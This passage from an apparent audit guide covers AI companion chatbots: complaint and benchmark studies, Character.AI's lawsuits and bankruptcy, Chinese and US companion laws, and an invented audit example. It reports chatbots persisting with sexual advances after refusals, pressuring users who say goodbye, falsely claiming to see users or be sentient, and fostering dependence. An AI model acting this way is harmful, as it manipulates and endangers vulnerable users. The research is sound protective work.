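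In 177 of the reviews (22.1%), users described advances that continued despite their objections, sometimes after they had repeatedly written "no" or "stop". Another 106 (13.2%) mentioned unwanted photos, either sexual pictures from the chatbot or requests for pictures of the user. In 93 (11.6%), the advances led to a sales offer, such as a blurred picture that the user could see only by subscribing. Twenty-one reviewers said they were minors. Another 317 reviews were too vague to show what had happened.

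The 85 reviews (10.6%) about failed safety features are the most useful for an audit. Replika let users vote down a reply, tell the chatbot to stop, or choose a relationship such as friend, sibling or mentor. One user had picked "brother" to prevent flirting, and the chatbot flirted anyway. Luka could have argued that flirtation in general was part of the product, but hardly for a user who had chosen a limit the company itself offered.

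Complaints cannot show how common the problem was. The 800 reviews are about 0.5% of those collected, but unhappy users may be more likely to write a review, while others delete the app without writing one. People who welcomed the advances had nothing to report. The annotators also checked only the reviews that GPT-3.5 Turbo had flagged, so the count excludes any complaints it missed. Some reviewers also misunderstood the product. The chatbot told several users, probably falsely, that it could see them through their cameras, and some concluded that real people were typing the replies.

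Complaints are more useful for tracking change over time. They peaked at 2.97% of the month's reviews around December 2022, when Replika began letting male avatars send erotic selfies. The press took up the subject shortly afterward, so news coverage does not explain the peak. Complaints fell sharply after Luka restricted erotic role-play in early 2023, which it did after Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using Italians' personal data. A company that tracked complaints by month and product version could have noticed the rise within weeks.

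Researchers can avoid the bias in reviews by simulating the users. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Juneja and Lomidze (2026) had nine simulated users, including some with depression and eating disorders, talk to Replika in 25 high-risk scenarios. In 1,674 exchanges, Replika frequently mirrored or normalised talk of self-harm, disordered eating and violent fantasies. Because the users were simulated, the test could not measure how these replies affect people.

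### What companion apps say to a goodbye

A goodbye is one of the easiest refusals for a chatbot to recognise. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how six popular apps respond to goodbyes. The researchers had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then send a scripted farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They repeated this 200 times per app, for 1,200 farewells in total, and two of them classified the replies.

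| App | Manipulative replies to 200 farewells |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Excluding Flourish, a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, the share was 37.4% (374 of 1,000). The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claims that the chatbot would suffer if left alone, and role-play in which it grabbed the user by the arm. These figures come from short chats with new users in 2025, and a chatbot may respond differently to someone who has used it for two years. But the result for Flourish shows that an app can offer emotional support without pressuring users to stay.

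The researchers then tested whether the tactics work. They asked 1,161 American adults to talk for 15 minutes to a chatbot made for the experiment and then say goodbye. The chatbot replied with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative messages, assigned at random. After the neutral goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted "to say one more thing" before they went, they sent an average of 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. The other four tactics produced averages of between 0.93 and 1.59 messages.

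Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger led people to write back after all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. In about three quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many people replied only to be polite. A company that treats longer sessions as a sign of satisfaction would wrongly count all of these people as satisfied.

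The participants were paid to have one short conversation, so the experiment cannot show how such replies affect someone who has grown attached over months. A follow-up found the "one more thing" reply equally effective after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation, which suggests that it works even without attachment.

### Benchmarks for companionship

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025), a benchmark from researchers at the AI company Hugging Face, covers a much wider range of situations than goodbyes. The researchers started from 53 Reddit posts in which people described their relationships with AI. They identified 31 behaviours, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people, and had three AI models write messages typical of each. After some editing, this gave 368 prompts. In one, the user thanks the chatbot for being the only one who truly understands.

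Another model, Qwen-3, rates each answer for eight traits. Four reinforce companionship: agreeing too much, acting human, keeping the user talking and setting the chatbot above other people. The other four maintain a boundary: referring the user to other people, saying that the chatbot cannot replace a professional, saying that it is a program and declining to play a human role.

All four models in the 2025 test reinforced companionship more than they maintained boundaries. Google's Gemma-3 did this the most and Microsoft's Phi-4 the least. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most likely to resist being treated as a person when users wrote about love or friendship, but it set few boundaries with users who described loneliness, grief or anxiety. Boundaries tended to weaken as users became more vulnerable, which was the finding that most worried Kaffee and colleagues. Few answers set the chatbot above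 other people.

Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2026) added newer OpenAI models for the conference version of their paper. On the project's *AI-Companionship Leaderboard*, GPT-5 mini scores 80.5, between Gemma-3 (95.2) and Phi-4 (59.5). Higher scores evidently mean more reinforcement, since the order matches the one in the paper.

INTIMA has two weaknesses as a safety test. Some answers that count as reinforcing, such as being glad that the conversations help, are things a kind stranger might say, so a high score is not a measure of harm. Each test is also a single message, whereas attachment develops over many. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) applied INTIMA's labels to longer conversations and found that models could answer equally personal messages differently depending on what the user had confided earlier. Some of the difference lasted for several turns after the user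 returned to small talk.

Two newer benchmarks test longer conversations. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 play four invented users, including a recently widowed retiree, who start with an ordinary topic and grow more attached over up to 12 turns. They ran 800 conversations with eight models that were freely available in April 2026. When the user treated the chatbot as human, declared affection and depended on it for decisions at the same time, six of the eight models reinforced the attachment more than they did in ordinary conversations. The other two were Claude models. On a scale from 0 to 3, average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older Grok model.

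Claude Sonnet 4 was also the main judge, so it might have favoured models from its own family. This bias is unlikely to explain the ranking, because GPT-5.2, the second judge, ranked the models in almost the same order. But the two judges reached opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons, largely because they drew the line between "boundary-maintaining" and "neutral" in different places. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the lowest score to 52% of replies, and GPT-5.2 gave it to 9%. The people who classified goodbyes agreed almost perfectly, perhaps because they were looking for a few specific tactics.

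*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models acting as companions, including the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. On average, the models behaved harmfully in 9.8% of one-turn conversations and 28.1% of seven-turn conversations. The simulated users were deliberately trying to provoke a particular failure, so these are not everyday rates. GPT-5.6 Luna did best, rising only from 1.2% to 5.4%, while Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, rose from 23% to 58%. Even the five safest models did worse on manipulation, control, disregard and infidelity than on more familiar dangers such as hate speech. A company that tested its companion only with a general safety benchmark could therefore miss the harms most typical of its product.

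### Character.AI and its young users

*A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI's founders preferred to let users decide what the product was for. A large share of the users were children and teenagers, and many formed close emotional bonds with the characters. A company can't classify such bonds as misuse if it hasn't defined the product's intended use.

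Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued late that year, accusing the company of abusing him sexually and emotionally. Other families also sued. According to *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark paper that recounts the cases, the company reached settlements in principle in January 2026 and did not disclose the sums. Because of the settlements, no court decided whether the product's design had caused the deaths.

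In late 2025, about a year after the first lawsuit, Character.AI banned users under 18 from open-ended chat. This limit is clear, and an auditor could partly test it by opening accounts with different stated ages, but it is much harder to test what happens when a 15-year-old claims to be 20. Other companies promise less. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026) compared the policies of six romantic AI platforms, all of which claim to protect minors. The Chinese app Maoxiang keeps verified minors in a restricted mode until they turn 18. Grok admits users aged 13 and over and warns them of sexual content, but its policies describe no restricted mode for minors.

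Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Investors had once valued it at more than a billion dollars, but it had large legal bills and its income did not cover the cost of running the service.

### What happens to the chats when a provider fails

Users' private chats may be among a bankrupt companion-chatbot company's most valuable assets. Character.AI held chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, according to 42 state attorneys general cited by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. The attorneys general opposed the sale and said the company had promised users never to sell their data, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The company replied that its privacy policy allowed the transfer. The Justice Department's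 bankruptcy official and many of the states asked for an independent privacy ombudsman. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a digest of press reports.

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company only a few weeks old, won the auction in early December. Character.AI had tried to keep the bidder's backer, the New York investment firm Octave Advisors, secret until the judge insisted on disclosure. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) puts the bid at more than $32 million in cash and other consideration. The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately won a licence to some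 of the technology, along with certain legal claims, for $20 million. The sale still needed the court's approval.

Character.AI said that the service would continue and that user data would move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. That exception protects only the children the company has identified, so if a 14-year-old had signed up as an adult and the company never detected it, those chats would go to the buyer.

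A provider can reduce this risk by deleting old chats after a fixed period, so that they cannot be sold if it goes bankrupt. But many users want a companion that remembers them, and investigators may need the records after a death. With a written retention rule, users would at least know, before they confide in the chatbot, how long their chats will be kept. The buyer can also change the old company's limits on the chatbot's behaviour, although Character.AI's chief executive said the new owner was committed to its safety standards.

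### The dispute over warmth

Researchers who want tighter limits argue that a companion's warmth makes people depend on it. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the five most popular dedicated companion apps, including Replika, screen by screen. All five imitated people closely and used interface tricks that benefited the company to the user's detriment. The researchers want regulators to strengthen consumer protection. Singh and colleagues see the danger in small steps: the user expresses a little more attachment, the chatbot accepts it, and the next step begins from there.

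Other evidence suggests that a colder chatbot, or a sudden change in a warm one, can also hurt people. Luka's restriction of erotic role-play in 2023 reduced complaints about harassment, but De Freitas and colleagues note that some users reacted with something like grief. A company that looked only at complaints about unwanted advances would have missed this harm. Singh and colleagues also cite research in which some Replika users said the chatbot had stopped their suicidal thoughts. These self-reports do not prove that the chatbot saved them, but a company should take them seriously before it switches a feature off overnight. In the month-long ChatGPT trial, a neutral voice was not reliably safer than an engaging one.

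*CompanionBench* distinguishes real support, such as knowing when to challenge a user, from a performance of warmth, which this dispute often treats as the same thing. Models made for role-play ranked near the bottom, even though they were the most immersive. If that result holds in real use, a company could remove much of the performed warmth without removing the support.

The case for limits is strongest for specific behaviours, such as pleading with users to stay or claiming to be better than their friends. Nobody has shown that these behaviours benefit lonely people, and a chatbot can be kind without them. The evidence on warmth in general is too mixed to justify banning it. The case is also stronger for limits that exist from the first day, because a limit added two years later takes away something users already have and may feel like a bereavement.

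### Why companies find it hard to police themselves

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, all of which tend to grow with use. Some of the behaviours that the limits would restrict are associated with heavier use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long. After the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. These are correlations, and people who enjoy long conversations may be more romantic. Even so, a manager looking at usage figures would have a reason not to restrict either behaviour.

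Customers' disapproval would lead a company to drop its crudest goodbye tactic but not its most effective one. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of the goodbye replies and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app, on a scale of 0 to 100. The reply in which the chatbot grabs the user scored 74, against 46 for a neutral reply. The "one more thing" reply, which had kept people talking the longest, scored 43, which was not significantly different from neutral.

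Inside the company, the drawbacks of a limit are also easier to see than its benefits. If a product manager removes the "one more thing" reply, the number of messages may fall the same week. Any reduction in users' dependence may take months to appear, and the company will see it only if somebody measures it. The manager needs a rule that stays in force when usage drops, and someone whose pay does not depend on usage must have the power to enforce it.

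An auditor can't do much until the company has a specific written rule, because a policy of "treating users with respect" would let it defend almost any reply. If the policy forbids the chatbot from answering a goodbye with a question, a reproach or a new topic, the auditor can ask for 200 randomly chosen goodbyes from last month and count the replies that break the rule.

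## Companion-chatbot laws in China and the United States

A law can supply the specific written rule an auditor needs. ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company decide whether and when its chatbot should suggest a break, but Chinese law requires companion apps to remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025, California's in January 2026 and China's in July 2026.

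A company with a certified management system has to identify such rules and build them into the system as requirements. For the two-hour reminder, it would need someone responsible for the feature, a test before each release and records showing that the reminders appeared. If an update breaks the timer, the company has a nonconformity, even if no user complains and its own risk assessment rates the failure as low risk.

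### Who the Chinese Measures cover

Five Chinese government bodies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026. The Measures took effect on 15 July. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a translation by the Japanese law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, contains all 32 articles.

The Measures apply to services that offer the public in China *ongoing* emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research are exempt if they involve no such interaction. The word "ongoing" and the exemptions were not in the draft that the CAC released for comment in December 2025 (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025), which covered any human-like service that interacted emotionally with people. Carnegie Endowment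 (2026) warned that the burden on companies would depend heavily on whether the rules covered only companions or nearly all chatbots.

The final text narrows the scope, but the boundary is still difficult to draw, because a general assistant can become a companion if it remembers a user's troubles and asks about them the next day. The Measures do not mention foreign providers, and Latham & Watkins considers the rules unlikely to apply to services run from abroad (*China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026).

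### What the Measures require

Article 9 of the Measures requires providers to have management systems for reviewing their algorithms, ethics, content, data security and emergency response. This resembles ISO/IEC 42001, but the Measures also restrict the objectives a company may set. Article 10 bars providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. A company certified to the standard with a target for longer conversations would have to consider whether that target amounted to a prohibited goal.

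Providers may not pander to users excessively, induce dependence or addiction, and damage users' real relationships. They also may not emotionally manipulate users into unreasonable decisions that harm the users' interests. When a provider finds that a user is becoming overly dependent, it must remind the user, for example in a pop-up window, that an AI is producing the replies.

China's requirement to remind users after two hours of continuous use applies to every user. Latham & Watkins and Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) describe it as a duty towards dependent users only, but the final text contains no such limit. The reminder will miss many heavy users, because someone who chats for half an hour ten times a day would never see it. People spent more than 70 minutes a day on average with MiniMax's companion apps Xingye and Talkie, according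 to Sixth Tone's *China Drafts Rules to Regulate AI ‘Boyfriends’ and ‘Girlfriends’*.

When a user asks to leave through a button, a voice command or a keyword, the provider must stop the service promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. This comes close to banning the "one more thing" reply that kept people talking in the goodbye experiment. A company could argue that "I should go to bed" is not a keyword and so does not trigger the rule. In *完善拟人化互动服务的权利保障方案* (2026), an essay in the newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报), Cui Jingzi argues for a broader reading, in which the system responds at once to any expressed wish to stop and applies no emotional pressure.

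*Crisis response.* If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must offer calming words and encourage the user to seek help. If a user is clearly in a life-threatening state, such as attempting suicide, the provider must help and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The same duty applies to users who face or have suffered a major financial loss. The draft would also have required a human to intervene immediately in a suicide crisis. The final text lets the provider decide how to help, so an automated response might be enough as long as somebody reaches the contact.

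Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner, a virtual relative or any similar intimate relationship. Other companion services need a guardian's consent if the user is under 14. Providers must take effective measures to identify minors and switch them to a mode with time limits and regular reminders of reality, where guardians can block characters and restrict spending. The draft required a guardian's consent for all minors. It would also have banned services that simulate an elderly user's relatives, but the final text requires only that providers give elderly users guidance, risk warnings and prompt help.

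Users can copy and delete their chat histories. A provider needs separate consent to train models on interaction data that counts as sensitive personal information. The draft required this consent for interaction data in general.

### Assessments and penalties

A provider must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial CAC office when it launches a companion service or feature, when new technology changes the service significantly, or when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The topics assessed include how the provider recognises users in crisis, how long people use the service, how old they are, and what happened to their complaints. The provincial office reviews the reports each year and can inspect a provider on site if it failed to carry out the assessment properly. App stores must check that a companion app has completed its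 assessment before they list it.

These assessments require a provider to examine how its product is actually used, which an ISO/IEC 42001 audit may cover only superficially. But the provider assesses itself, and the Measures set no pass mark.

The authorities first apply existing laws, such as those on personal data. Where these provide no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning, order corrections and suspend new registrations. If a company refuses to comply or the case is serious, they can stop the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. If the violation harms someone's life or health, the fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000 at most. Xingye and Talkie earned more than $18.7 million in nine months, which is about $30,000 every ten hours. Removal from the app stores would hurt a company of that size much more than the fine.

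### The first months of enforcement

Much of the change came before the Measures took effect. In April and May 2026, reporters found companion apps that let anyone skip the teenage mode with one tap and had built-in characters that made sexual remarks. 南都N视频's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) reports that one of these apps, EchoMe, left the app stores after the local CAC office intervened, and that Shanghai's office had removed 14,000 user-made or built-in AI characters that broke the rules.

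The largest companies closed the features that let users create their own characters in ByteDance's Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and Tencent's Yuanbao. Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing, told 南都N视频 that the platforms had too many characters to check whether each was a work tool or had become a companion, so they closed them all to be safe.

*给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (钟, 2026) reports that several other apps now require adults to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number, and that some apps lock minors out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. One app, whose name roughly means "Meow Phone", had an identity check by mid-July but still offered sexualised characters, including one described as a 16-year-old girl. An auditor who only confirmed that the app had an identity check would have missed these characters.

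*AI伴侣乱象调查续* (彭, 2026) describes a four-month campaign to protect minors online, which the CAC began in July. The campaign targets suggestive AI characters and includes checks on how minors can get out of the restricted mode. Formal penalties under the Measures are harder to find. *国家网信办发布近期网络安全等领域执法典型案例* (新华网, 2026), published two months after the Measures took effect, lists ten enforcement cases, none of which cites the Measures. Two of the cases concern AI services without the required labels or assessments, and the CAC handled both under older rules.

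### Chinese standards are still in preparation

The Measures direct the state to promote technical standards for companion services, but they do not require certification or mention ISO/IEC 42001. On the day the Measures took effect, Fan Kefeng of the China Electronics Standardization Institute listed supporting standards among the next steps (郭, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*).

SESEC, the European standards office in China, expected China's mandatory standard for labelling AI-generated content, GB 45438-2025, to apply to companion services. In June 2026, China's national cybersecurity standards committee published draft guidelines on AI applications involving minors and took comments until 16 August, according to USITO's *TC260's Five National Standards for Public Comments* (2026).

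The Measures are hard to turn into numbers. In 法治日报's *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接* (2026), Ma Yufei points out that a companion's influence comes from its designed personality, the timing and strength of its emotional responses, and its growing memory of the user. A reviewer who reads one reply at a time will not see that influence. Ma wants standards to translate legal rules into design parameters and test methods, but also asks who should have to meet them: the developer of the underlying model, the company that fine-tunes it, the operator of the app, or the maker of the device. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control for dividing such responsibilities, but the companies have to agree on the division themselves.

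### California's SB 243 and New York's law

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. A general assistant could therefore fall under the law even if its developer never advertised it as a companion. The law exempts customer-service bots and most video-game characters.

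If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly disclose that it is an AI. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to users unless there is a protocol to prevent it from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 would let a company keep the same document private. Publication lets outsiders compare what different companies promise.

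When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that they are talking to an AI and, by default, remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Unlike the Chinese Measures, SB 243 has no general ban on romantic role-play with minors.

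From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made, along with their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. If referrals double, the operator may have more users in crisis, a better detector or more users overall. An auditor should therefore ask for the total number of users, any changes to the detector, and the share of crisis cases the detector missed in a sample reviewed by people.

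Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. If an update disabled the break reminder for 10,000 users the operator knows are minors, and each could show an injury from one missed reminder, damages would come to $10 million, hundreds of times the maximum fine under the Chinese Measures. But it would be difficult to prove that a missing reminder caused an injury.

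New York's shorter law requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. Operators must also tell users of any age that the companion is not human, at the start of an interaction (once a day is enough) and at least every three hours if it continues. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

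### Proposals for independent audits

Neither SB 243 nor New York's law requires an independent audit. An earlier version of SB 243 would have made operators submit to regular third-party audits, but California's legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

In January 2026, OpenAI and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media merged their rival proposals for a California ballot measure. Their joint text, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, called for independent audits of the risks that AI products pose to children, with reports to the state's attorney general. Reviewing a company's procedures would not be enough to assess those risks. Auditors would also need to test the product by opening accounts as 13-year-olds and holding long conversations on difficult subjects, and to find out how many children were using the adult version.

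China has a narrower requirement that providers audit whether their handling of minors' personal data complies with the law, either themselves or by hiring a specialist. Separate Chinese rules on AI ethics, also from 2026, require expert review of certain high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health, according to Latham & Watkins. That could bring outside judgement into the design of a companion chatbot, but an ethics review before launch cannot show how users will fare after a year.

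### Legal credit for following a standard

Some American laws reward companies for following a recognised framework. Colorado's original AI Act, passed in 2024, named ISO/IEC 42001 in two provisions. The first required companies that used high-risk AI for decisions about matters such as jobs or loans to have a risk management programme, and listed the standard and NIST's framework as benchmarks for judging whether the programme was reasonable. The second gave companies a defence if they discovered and corrected a violation themselves and otherwise complied with a recognised framework such as ISO/IEC 42001.

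The defence in Colorado's Act depended on what the company did, so a certificate would have been useful evidence but not conclusive. The defence also had little relevance to companion chatbots, which rarely make hiring decisions. Colorado's legislators postponed the Act to June 2026 and have continued to amend it, so a company would need to check the text in force before relying on any credit for ISO/IEC 42001.

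Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide or self-harm. A company has a defence if it finds a violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another nationally or internationally recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 could plausibly qualify, though the law does not name it.

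Such provisions give companies a reason to look for their own mistakes, since a fault they find themselves can cost them less than one found by others. But a company might adopt the framework mainly for the defence and put its effort into records that will look good in court. Colorado and Texas limit this danger by tying the defence to the discovery of an actual violation, which offers users much more than a law that protected every certificate holder would.

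### What an auditor can verify

The duties in these laws call for different kinds of evidence:

| Duty | Where it applies | Kind of evidence | What an auditor could examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the crisis protocol | California | Document | The company's website |
| Obtain a guardian's consent for users under 14 | China | Document | Consent records for a sample of accounts |
| File safety assessments or annual reports | China, California | Document | The report and the data behind it |
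| Disclose that the chatbot is an AI | China, California, New York | Product test | New conversations, and long ones in New York |
| Remind users of the time or to take a break | China, California (known minors) | Product test | Timed sessions |
| Stop when the user asks to leave | China | Product test | Replies to scripted goodbyes |
| Let users copy and delete their chats | China | Product test | Requests from test accounts |
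| Keep minors away from virtual partners and relatives | China | Product test and outcome data | Accounts opened as minors; estimates of minors in the adult version |
| Guide users in crisis towards help | China, California, New York | Product test and outcome data | Scripted crises; a reviewed sample of real conversations |
| Reach a guardian or emergency contact | China | Product test and outcome data | Drills; past alerts and how long each took |
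| Avoid inducing emotional dependence | China | Outcome data | Changes in users' dependence and social contact over months |

A management-system audit can easily cover the first three rows. The auditor can read the company's product test results or ask to watch a test, and can check a two-hour reminder in an afternoon. The last row is the hardest because no document or short test can show whether users are becoming dependent. In 钟's article, the education scholar Yao Rong warns that a pop-up and a minors' mode do not prove that a platform has done its duty. Yao would also consider whether the design encourages people to keep talking and whether the company acts effectively when it finds a risk.

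A certificate does not establish that a company obeys the law, since ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that a management-system certification audit is not a legal compliance audit. The auditor checks whether the company has a sound way of identifying and meeting its legal duties, and tests this on a sample. The sample may miss a feature that breaks the law, and the certificate's scope may exclude the companion app. A certificate from June 2026 remained valid when the Chinese Measures took effect in July, but the next surveillance audit might not come until the following summer. Only regulators and courts can decide whether a company has violated the Measures or SB 243.

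### Objections to the laws

Zhang Linghan argues that companies cannot tell when they must intervene, because the Measures do not quantify either "inducing addiction" or the emotional state that requires human help. Failing to intervene can hurt someone, and so can intervening needlessly. If a companion app with a million users wrongly flagged one in a thousand of them as being in crisis, and the company acted on every alert, about 1,000 families would get a frightening call about someone who was not in danger. Some users would stop confiding in anyone.

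A fixed threshold would make compliance easier to check, but nobody yet knows where to set it. A more practical approach, which the Measures allow but do not require, is for companies to have a person review serious alerts before contacting a family and to publish the error rates.

董 and 汪 (2026) object in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the Measures use only age to decide who is vulnerable. Minors and the elderly get special protections, so a healthy 70-year-old gets extra safety warnings while a 30-year-old with psychosis does not. 董 and 汪 would add mental condition as a criterion. That would direct protection towards people who need it, but companies would have to collect or infer sensitive information about their users' health.

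Identity checks already create a similar privacy problem. A Chinese companion app may now hold a user's legal name and identity number alongside confessions the user has made to nobody else. A leak would be far more damaging than one from an anonymous service, and a company that goes bankrupt may try to sell its users' chats, as Character.AI did in late 2026. Supporters can reply that without identity checks, a child could get around the ban on virtual partners for minors by entering a different birth year. The Measures also require encryption and, in general, the user's consent before a provider gives chats to third parties. California avoids some of the privacy risk by protecting only users whom the operator *knows* to be minors, but this gives operators a reason not to find out. A separate service that confirmed only that a user was over 18 would ease the conflict between age checks and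 privacy.

Many adults in China lost their companion chatbots, although the rules do not ban companions for adults. 中国新闻周刊's *擦边”，一夜终结* (2026) describes Cheng Lu, who had confided in a character on Doubao for a year and a half, including a period when friends dismissed her troubles as self-pity. She cried at the notice of its closure. Another user, Yang Shuming, had made a chatbot with the voice and memories of a boyfriend who died in a car accident in June. The closure notice arrived four days after Yang finished it, and to Yang it felt like losing him again.

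Defenders of the Measures can reply that the companies chose to close these features and that the state encourages companionship for the elderly and other groups. Regulators also have reason to worry about children. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). But regulators could have foreseen that a platform with millions of user-made characters would find it cheaper to delete them all than to check each one. Some users moved to other companion apps, according to Sixth Tone, and a smaller app may have fewer people working on safety.

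A better rule on closures would have spared users some of this distress without weakening the protection of minors. The Measures require advance notice but set no minimum period. Qwen announced on 4 July that it would disable user-made characters on 10 July, and users would lose their previous conversations (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). Doubao gave its users until 15 October to save their data or move it to Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app.

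## A worked example: preparing a companion chatbot for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit

Larkfield is an invented company with 90 employees. Its app, Evenfall, also invented, is a companion chatbot for adults with 2 million weekly users. Larkfield rents the language model behind the app from a larger AI developer, but it writes the companion's personality, stores what the companion remembers about each user and decides when the app sends messages. A health insurer that may offer Evenfall to its members has asked Larkfield for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

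This example uses two of Larkfield's risks to trace the work from scope statement to audit finding. The app may miss signs that a user is suicidal, and the companion may pressure a user who says goodbye. All figures for Evenfall are made up unless they come from a named source.

### The scope statement

Larkfield's first draft covers "the Evenfall chatbot". That wording leaves out notifications, which the marketing team writes and the app sends hours after a conversation. The companion could accept a goodbye politely, then send a notification at midnight saying it has been alone ever since, and no auditor would look at the message. Users can take such messages seriously. One person interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) saw a companion's unprompted messages as a sign that it might need company more than the user did.

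The final version includes them:

> The AI management system covers designing, testing, operating and monitoring the Evenfall companion app, including its character instructions, memory, notifications, crisis detector and human review team. Larkfield is an AI producer and AI provider, and a customer of the company that supplies its language model. The scope includes choosing and testing that model but not training it. The statement of applicability is version 1.3, dated 2 November 2026.

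### Finding the hazards

Larkfield starts from a published taxonomy of psychological risks to avoid relying on its own imagination. For *From Lived Experience to Insight*, Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024) surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health problems about harm they had suffered from conversations with AI. The taxonomy lists 19 AI behaviours (such as emotional insensitivity), 21 negative impacts (such as social withdrawal) and 15 contexts (such as a wish for companionship).

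The lists allow 19 × 21 × 15 = 5,985 combinations, which is too many to discuss. Larkfield picks the two contexts that fit its users best, companionship and seeking mental health advice, and goes through the 19 behaviours for each, which makes 38 short discussions. In each discussion, the clinical lead (a psychologist), a product manager and a customer support agent ask which impacts could follow. They keep looking after the first answer because Chandra and colleagues found that the same behaviour can harm people differently. A harmful suggestion made one user distrust AI and physically harmed another, who was struggling with body image.

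Missing a crisis is a form of emotional insensitivity, so the team finds that hazard quickly. Under the behaviour called "denial of service", they find a hazard they had not considered. A survey participant had asked an AI for ways to reduce anxiety, and its poorly explained refusal made the anxiety worse. A companion that recognises a crisis, gives a phone number and ends the chat could also make a user's anxiety worse. Larkfield therefore requires the companion to keep talking after it shows the crisis line.

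The taxonomy's 19 behaviours don't include pressuring a user who wants to leave. The closest are persuasion and overly human-like replies. About 70% of the episodes in the survey involved ChatGPT, which may explain the gap. Larkfield adds the hazard of pressure at goodbyes from the study by De Freitas and colleagues. Larkfield also can't use the survey to estimate how likely any hazard is, because the researchers recruited only people who had already had a bad experience.

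### The risk entries

Larkfield borrows the essay-marking company's scoring grid, with its threshold of 12, and adds one rule, which is to treat any risk with a severity of 5, however unlikely. Without that rule, it could have accepted the first of these risks and done nothing:

| | Missed suicidal crisis | Pressure at a goodbye |
|---|---|---|
| What could happen | A user shows signs of suicidal intent, and the app misses them or replies harmfully | A user says goodbye, and the companion pleads, reproaches or brings up something new, at once or in a later notification |
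| Score | 5 × 2 = 10 | 3 × 5 = 15 |
| Treatment | Detector, immediate crisis card, human review of alerts, tested replies | Goodbye rule in the companion's instructions, filter on replies, no notifications that express need |
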